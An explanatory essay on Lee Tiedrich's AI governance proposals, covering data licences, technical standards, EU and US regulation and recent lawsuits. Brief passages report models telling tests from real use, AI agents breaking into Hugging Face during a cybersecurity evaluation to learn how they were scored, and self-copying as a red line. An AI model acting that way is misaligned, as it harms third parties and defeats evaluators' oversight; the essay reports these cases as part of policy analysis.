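Suppose a university records 900 hours of speech in a minority language from 1,200 volunteers. It publishes the recordings for "non-commercial use" and requires credit, but defines neither term. A doctoral student elsewhere trains a speech recognition model on them and puts it online for anyone to use. Two years later, a company downloads the model, adapts it with its own call-centre recordings and sells a transcription service.

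The student's training was probably non-commercial. In the EU, the copyright exception for scientific research might have allowed it anyway, in which case the licence's conditions might not have applied. The problem arises with the model's release, because the licence does not say whether its limits also apply to the model. The company never had the recordings and never accepted the licence, so the university has no contract to enforce against it.

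A licence with fuller definitions could have dealt with each item separately:

| Item | Licence as published | A possible fuller licence |
|---|---|---|
| The recordings | Non-commercial use, with credit | The same, with both terms defined |
| The student's cleaned-up copies | Unclear | Same limits as the recordings |
| The trained model | Unclear | Free for research; commercial use needs a paid licence |
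| Customers' transcripts | Unclear | No restrictions |

The student would then have had to pass the limit on, and the company would have seen it before downloading the model and could have paid the university or used a different model. The university might instead have preferred to allow commercial models, because speakers of a minority language need products that work in their language. With a standard form, the university would at least have had to choose before publishing.

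The fuller licence still fails if the student ignores it. The university could sue the student, who probably has little money, while the company could say that it relied on the terms it saw. The licence also doesn't settle the volunteers' rights. They agreed to take part in research, and if EU privacy law applies, selling a product based on their voices may need a new legal basis.

### How many forms, and whose ethics

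Tiedrich and colleagues favour a range of standard contracts, since a hospital and a weather service need different terms. At least one of their interviewees thought there might already be too many open-source and Creative Commons licences, and wanted more consolidation for data. The 2022 report does not settle how many there should be. The later study suggests a compromise in which every licence shares core terms and the parties add optional clauses. This could easily lead to too many licences again, since just five optional clauses allow 32 combinations. Users would then have to read each licence to know its terms, whereas much of the appeal of Creative Commons is that they can recognise a licence without reading it.

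Uniform terms also face an objection in principle. *NOODL An Experiment in Equitable Data Licensing*, published by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, argues that offering a local researcher and a multinational the same terms for a language dataset lets the company extract the value. NOODL, a licence for African language data, has tiered terms instead. Tarkowski's *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing* reports that the licence covers only one dataset so far, so it is too early to know whether tiers work on a larger scale.

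Some practitioners in the Duke study doubted whether licences should refer to codes of ethics. A code can change after the parties sign, leaving them unsure what they have agreed to. Naming a dated version would solve that, but could tie them to an outdated code. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of templates, avoid the problem by writing the restrictions into the licence. They forbid uses such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime, or diagnosing a medical condition without human oversight. In *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, McDuff, Korjakow and Cambo (2024) argue that developers will adopt responsible licensing only if clauses restricting use become standard.

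### Contracts as a safety measure

The 2023 report extends this idea to models that developers release openly. Tiedrich and Avdulla describe growing concern that bad actors will misuse these models, and say contracts could help, together with enforcement, technical tools and codes of conduct. They are right to be cautious. A licence can forbid dangerous uses and give the developer grounds to sue, but it restrains only people who accept it and whom a court can reach, and the developer may never learn who downloaded the model. Someone planning a fraud or a cyberattack is already willing to break the criminal law, so they are unlikely to worry about breaching a contract.

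Established companies are more likely to follow licence terms because they have lawyers, as well as assets and reputations to protect. A medical software firm might well keep a doctor involved because its licence requires one. Such terms would make careless use less likely but would do very little to prevent deliberate misuse, the committee's main concern.

### What came of the project

The committee planned to launch an AI Contract Terms Incubator in 2024. Participants from any country would be able to share draft clauses and comment on them. Tiedrich and Avdulla described it as still being planned, and it is unclear whether it ever opened. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition lists only the 2022 and 2023 reports as the project's publications.

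The Duke study has not yet led to a widely used licence either. MLCommons reported in March 2025 that no standard data licence had been widely adopted, much as Tiedrich and colleagues had found in 2022. *AI-Ready Licenses*, an entry in an online catalogue of data licences, lists the terms proposed by MLCommons, the Open Data Institute and Duke as "in progress". Its latest recorded update is the publication of the research in March 2025.

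Large companies have meanwhile made deals without standard terms. Constantin and colleagues count more than 30 licensing agreements between major publishers and AI companies by the end of 2024, some worth millions of dollars. Smaller publishers and developers were mostly shut out, partly because they lacked the legal and technical resources to negotiate. Tiedrich's standard terms would help these groups most, so the finding supports her diagnosis. *Rethinking AI data*, a related OECD post from March 2026, says that legal risk and confidentiality keep valuable data on private servers.

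The report by Constantin and colleagues is the first from VIADUCT, a data-sharing project run by the French research institute Inria. It deals mainly with EU law. The OECD put up a page for the report in February 2026, but OECD members did not approve the text. The report finds no single solution. Contracts that execute automatically could make licences cheaper for small firms, but it is unclear how to price a dataset or enforce the terms once someone has downloaded it.

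Constantin and colleagues also argue that even sophisticated legal frameworks will probably fail unless both sides gain financially. They think many earlier data-sharing projects concentrated on legal compliance or infrastructure and neglected business models. VIADUCT plans to start with the economics. Yann Dietrich, who co-wrote the report, had advised on Tiedrich's 2022 licensing report.

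## Law, technical standards and cooperation between countries

The scraping code and the standard contracts are both voluntary, and neither has made much progress. Tiedrich argues that laws face a similar difficulty, because a regulator can't enforce a rule until someone has worked out how to check whether a company is following it.

### Why a rule needs a test

A law is less useful "when nobody knows what to do to implement it", Tiedrich told the University of Maryland. For example, a company that wants to obey a law against discrimination by hiring software has to know which groups to compare, how large a difference is too large, and how often to measure. The regulator needs to know the same things and have some reason to trust the company's figures. The university reports that Tiedrich said testing frameworks, evaluation systems, shared standards and assurance mechanisms must exist. A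 test measures something about a system, such as its error rate, and a standard specifies which test to run and how. Assurance, such as an outside audit, gives other people reason to believe the result.

Once the tests exist, each government can decide how to use them. One can require companies to pass before they sell anything, while another only recommends the test. Both use the same measurements, so a company can sell in both places without repeating the tests. According to Maryland, this idea is central to Tiedrich's work, including her chapter "US Artificial Intelligence Regulation" in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a 2026 Springer book edited by Rangeley and Fairfax.

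Yoo argues in an essay that shared standards can also settle who is responsible for what when several companies build an AI product together. This is now typical, with one company supplying data, another the underlying model and a third the finished tool.

Tiedrich is right that rules about how a system performs need tests, but other rules don't. New York's law on the most advanced models, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a regulator can enforce that by checking the dates. Tests also don't have to come before the rules that need them, since a legal deadline can give companies a reason to develop the tests.

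### The comparison with drug regulation

Tiedrich compares AI governance to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. She argues that patients trust prescription drugs without understanding the chemistry because the drugs go through a system of testing, review and oversight, which has no equivalent for AI yet.

The comparison with FDA drug approval supports Tiedrich's case for tests much better than her case for letting countries make them voluntary. A manufacturer must show the FDA that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the agency can refuse approval. A developer can release a model even after a bad result on a voluntary test.

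The history of drug regulation also complicates her sequence. A liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required proof from well-controlled studies that drugs worked. The FDA did not set out in detail what such a study had to contain until 1970. Researchers already knew how to run controlled trials, but the legal duty came before the detailed standard and gave the industry a strong reason to meet it.

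AI is harder to test than a drug in at least one respect, which is a good reason not to copy the FDA's procedures. The International AI Safety Report found that some models now distinguish tests from real use, whereas a drug does not behave differently because it is in a trial.

### An invented case: the CV-screening tool

Suppose an American company sells software that ranks job applications. It tests the tool on 20,000 old applications, half from men and half from women. The tool selects 30% of the men and 21% of the women, so women succeed at 0.7 times the rate of men. A long-standing American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The engineers discover that the tool penalises gaps in employment. When they remove that factor and test again, the tool selects 27% of the women, which raises the ratio to 0.9. The company keeps a file with both tests, a description of the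 data, and instructions telling recruiters to review a sample of rejected applications.

The EU's AI Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, as the Estonian standards body EVS notes. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will need evidence of this kind, along with much other documentation, before it can sell the tool in Europe. In the United States, it can use the same file to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST, the US standards agency. The framework divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers assigning responsibility within the company, "map" covers identifying who uses the tool and whom it could harm, "measure" covers the two tests, and "manage" covers the fix.

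| | EU law | Voluntary US framework |
|---|---|---|
| The bias tests | Part of what the company must do before sale | The company's choice |
| Who first judges the result | The company, in a formal declaration | The company, if anyone |
| Who can demand the file later | Regulators | A court, if someone sues |
| If the company had ignored the 0.7 | Possible breach and fine | No penalty under the framework, though discrimination law still applies |

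The company used the results of one test twice, which is an example of regulatory interoperability. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines this as "intentional overlap and consistency between rules". Identical laws would go much further by imposing the same duties and penalties everywhere, and Tiedrich does not expect countries to adopt them. In a December 2024 talk published by the World Policy Conference (2024), she said that different countries will have different laws, "which is their prerogative", but she wants some harmonisation between them.

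The file would not meet the rules everywhere, even within the United States. New York City forbids employers to use such tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year, so the company's own tests would not count there. European regulators might ask about ethnicity, which the old applications may not record. A tool that is fair to American applicants might still be unfair to German ones. Countries therefore have to agree on what to measure, which data to use and who may do the testing, none of which a general framework like NIST's specifies.

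### Europe's law and its late standards

The hiring example fits Tiedrich's view that risk depends mainly on use. In the debate after her 2024 talk, also published by the World Policy Conference, she contrasted a meeting-scheduling assistant with AI used in criminal justice, lending or medicine. In what she calls "ethics and compliance by design", engineers, lawyers and ethics staff decide together, from the design stage, whether to use AI for a given purpose, then reduce the risks through testing, validation and human oversight. The approach is sensible, but it gives little guidance to a company whose ethics staff want to drop a profitable product.

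The AI Act follows similar reasoning. It bans a few uses, regulates high-risk systems before and after sale, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and leaves minimal-risk systems alone. General-purpose models do not fit these tiers well because their developers cannot foresee every use, so the Act regulates them by capability instead, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Tiedrich told The Regulatory Review in February 2026 that the tiers were a strength, and named as weaknesses the unfinished technical standards and complaints, including from smaller businesses, that the Act was too burdensome.

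The EU has since conceded much of this. It amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) acknowledges that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance "heavier than expected". The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due in August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover will follow in August 2028.

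The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, appeared the same month, about three years after the Commission first requested the standards in 2023. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Regulators presume that a company following such a standard complies with the part of the law the standard covers. EN 18286 sets requirements for a company's quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one part of a broader suite. The CV-screening company couldn't determine from EN 18286 alone whether 0.9 is good enough.

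The delay is the best evidence for Tiedrich's argument, but the same amendments contain evidence against it. They ban AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The EU expects safeguards to match the state of the art and gives examples, such as filters and training a model to refuse, but it did not wait for a technical standard to define them. Developers will be unsure about some borderline cases, but not about whether the ban covers an app that undresses people in photographs.

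### Voluntary review in Washington, compulsory audits in Illinois

Tiedrich told The Regulatory Review that the American approach to AI is deregulatory. Its aims are a "minimally burdensome" federal framework, limits on state regulation, and more exports of American AI. It also includes plans for an "AI evaluation ecosystem", the part closest to her own programme. She noted that differing state laws make compliance costlier and rights harder to enforce across state lines.

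An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary system in which developers can submit their most advanced models for federal review before release. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, calls it the first federal review framework for such models. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. That same month, the administration restricted access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A guide to US law by Legal 500, a directory of law firms, says the restrictions have raised doubts about how voluntary the reviews are. If companies suspect they will be penalized for refusing a review, they are not free to refuse, and they also lack the published criteria that a compulsory system would give them.

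On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers' safety practices. California already required transparency, and New York's law already provided for incident reporting and an oversight office. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the three laws share enough definitions and duties to form a coherent system. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would create a similar national system. It would require a third party to assess frontier models, which is stricter than the EU's practice of often accepting a company's own declaration.

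Illinois will be a useful test of Tiedrich's sequence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legal 500 reports that its implementation is still uncertain and that lawmakers expect to clarify it before then. If auditors have no agreed criteria by that date, their reports may be of little use, as she would predict. But the deadline could also push auditors and developers to agree on criteria much sooner than they otherwise would.

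California, New York and Illinois have put interoperability into binding law. They let developers meet some duties by following federal standards that are at least equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. Voluntary standards can gain legal force in other ways. Texas gives legal protection, known as a safe harbour, to organisations that align with NIST's framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* finds that such frameworks now influence how courts and regulators assess negligence, punitive damages and legal defences.

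Better technical guidance makes a law easier to follow, but it can't create the political support needed to keep the law, as Colorado shows. The state's 2024 law required risk management programmes that referred to NIST's framework, so companies had at least a general guide to compliance. Colorado repealed the law in 2026, before its main duties applied, and the replacement drops compulsory impact assessments.

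### The Hiroshima process and a possible compact

Tiedrich's preferred example of international cooperation is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023. It produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In her 2024 talk, she said the G7 was working with the OECD on a voluntary monitoring scheme. In February 2026, she cited a reporting framework that some companies were using. Common reporting makes companies easier to compare, but it provides much weaker assurance than an independent audit because companies describe their own practices.

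Britain now wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He proposes a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20. He has also indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill, and Tiedrich would probably like that order. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the EU is also considering a global deal. Countries can agree to human control fairly easily because the phrase commits them to little, but the independent checks would still need the tests that Tiedrich says are missing.

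The same lack of measurement affects her environmental work. She has co-chaired the Global Partnership on AI's committee on a responsible AI strategy for the environment. She said in 2024 that its reports cover ways AI could help with climate change and biodiversity loss, and gave better electricity grids and farming as examples. AI also uses a great deal of energy, and Tiedrich called for better ways to measure both its benefits and its impacts. Without them, a company can advertise the electricity its software might save while saying little about how much its data centres use.

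### Suing without an AI law

"To bring a lawsuit, you don't need a new AI law," Tiedrich told Maryland. She pointed to existing law on discrimination, consumer protection and copyright. For example, an employer is as liable when its software rejects applicants because of their race as when a manager does.

Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 test the remark on much larger questions. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Four days later, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing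 models. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

Both suits support Tiedrich's literal point, because the plaintiffs could file without a comprehensive AI statute, but winning may be harder. Legal 500 found in mid-2026 that courts had given hardly any guidance on how to divide liability for harm caused by AI. California will have to persuade a court that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, which is much easier with an accepted standard to compare them with. The nonprofits' request to halt an industry is even harder to win, since a judge may well think that decision belongs to legislators.

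The Hugging Face attack, which happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, also shows that tests of dangerous abilities can themselves cause harm. In an August 2026 investigation, the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. The infrastructure Tiedrich wants therefore has to include rules for running such tests safely.

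### Who writes the standards, and what cannot wait

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting is "dominated by a few large companies", and asked for the names of the employers of the experts who write the standards. The European Commission replied that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission checks the finished standards and sends observers to meetings, but it regards the drafting as a private, market-driven activity. A company that follows the standards is nevertheless legally presumed to have complied with the law. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

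In the United States, the AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that weak national standards could work as a moratorium by preventing states from passing stricter ones. It draws on an article by Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who argue that weak regulation is as bad as none.

Tiedrich can answer part of this. She wants academics and civil society involved as well as companies, and her argument doesn't require secret committees. Governments could publish the names of the experts' employers and pay for smaller groups to attend. AI Now's objection is harder for her to answer because her case for shared standards depends on each government being free to make them compulsory. A federal law that overrides the states would take that freedom from the states, but the companies would still have the standard they helped to write.

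The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote the opening chapter of the book that contains Tiedrich's, and the title of his chapter proposes "behavioral red lines" for intolerable risks. He told the US Senate in 2023 that regulators should remove systems from the market if they cross such lines, for instance by copying themselves or breaking into other computers. On this view, if a developer says such behavior is too difficult to prevent, that is a reason not to release the system. Russell therefore treats missing tests as a reason to delay the product, not the rule as Tiedrich does.

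Tiedrich could fairly reply that red lines need tests too, since someone has to establish whether a model can copy itself. That would still leave open who should bear the risk until the tests exist. Her willingness to wait for standards is defensible for a CV-screening tool, because a court can compensate a rejected applicant and the company can fix the software. It is much harder to defend for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because no later standard or lawsuit could undo the harm. Her emphasis on judging risk by how AI is used suggests treating the two cases differently, though she has not proposed binding limits for the second.

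### Teaching the framework

Tiedrich also explains these tools to people who will have to apply them. APCO lists talks at the Federal Judicial Center and the National Judicial College, which train American judges. At Maryland, she co-taught a course on algorithmic governance for computer science and information science students. One session covered NIST's framework, with the agency's former chief of AI as guest speaker. Students worked in groups to apply the framework to a realistic hypothetical, then presented their findings for critique. NIST lets users decide how much risk to tolerate, so two groups could follow the framework carefully and still disagree about whether to release a product.
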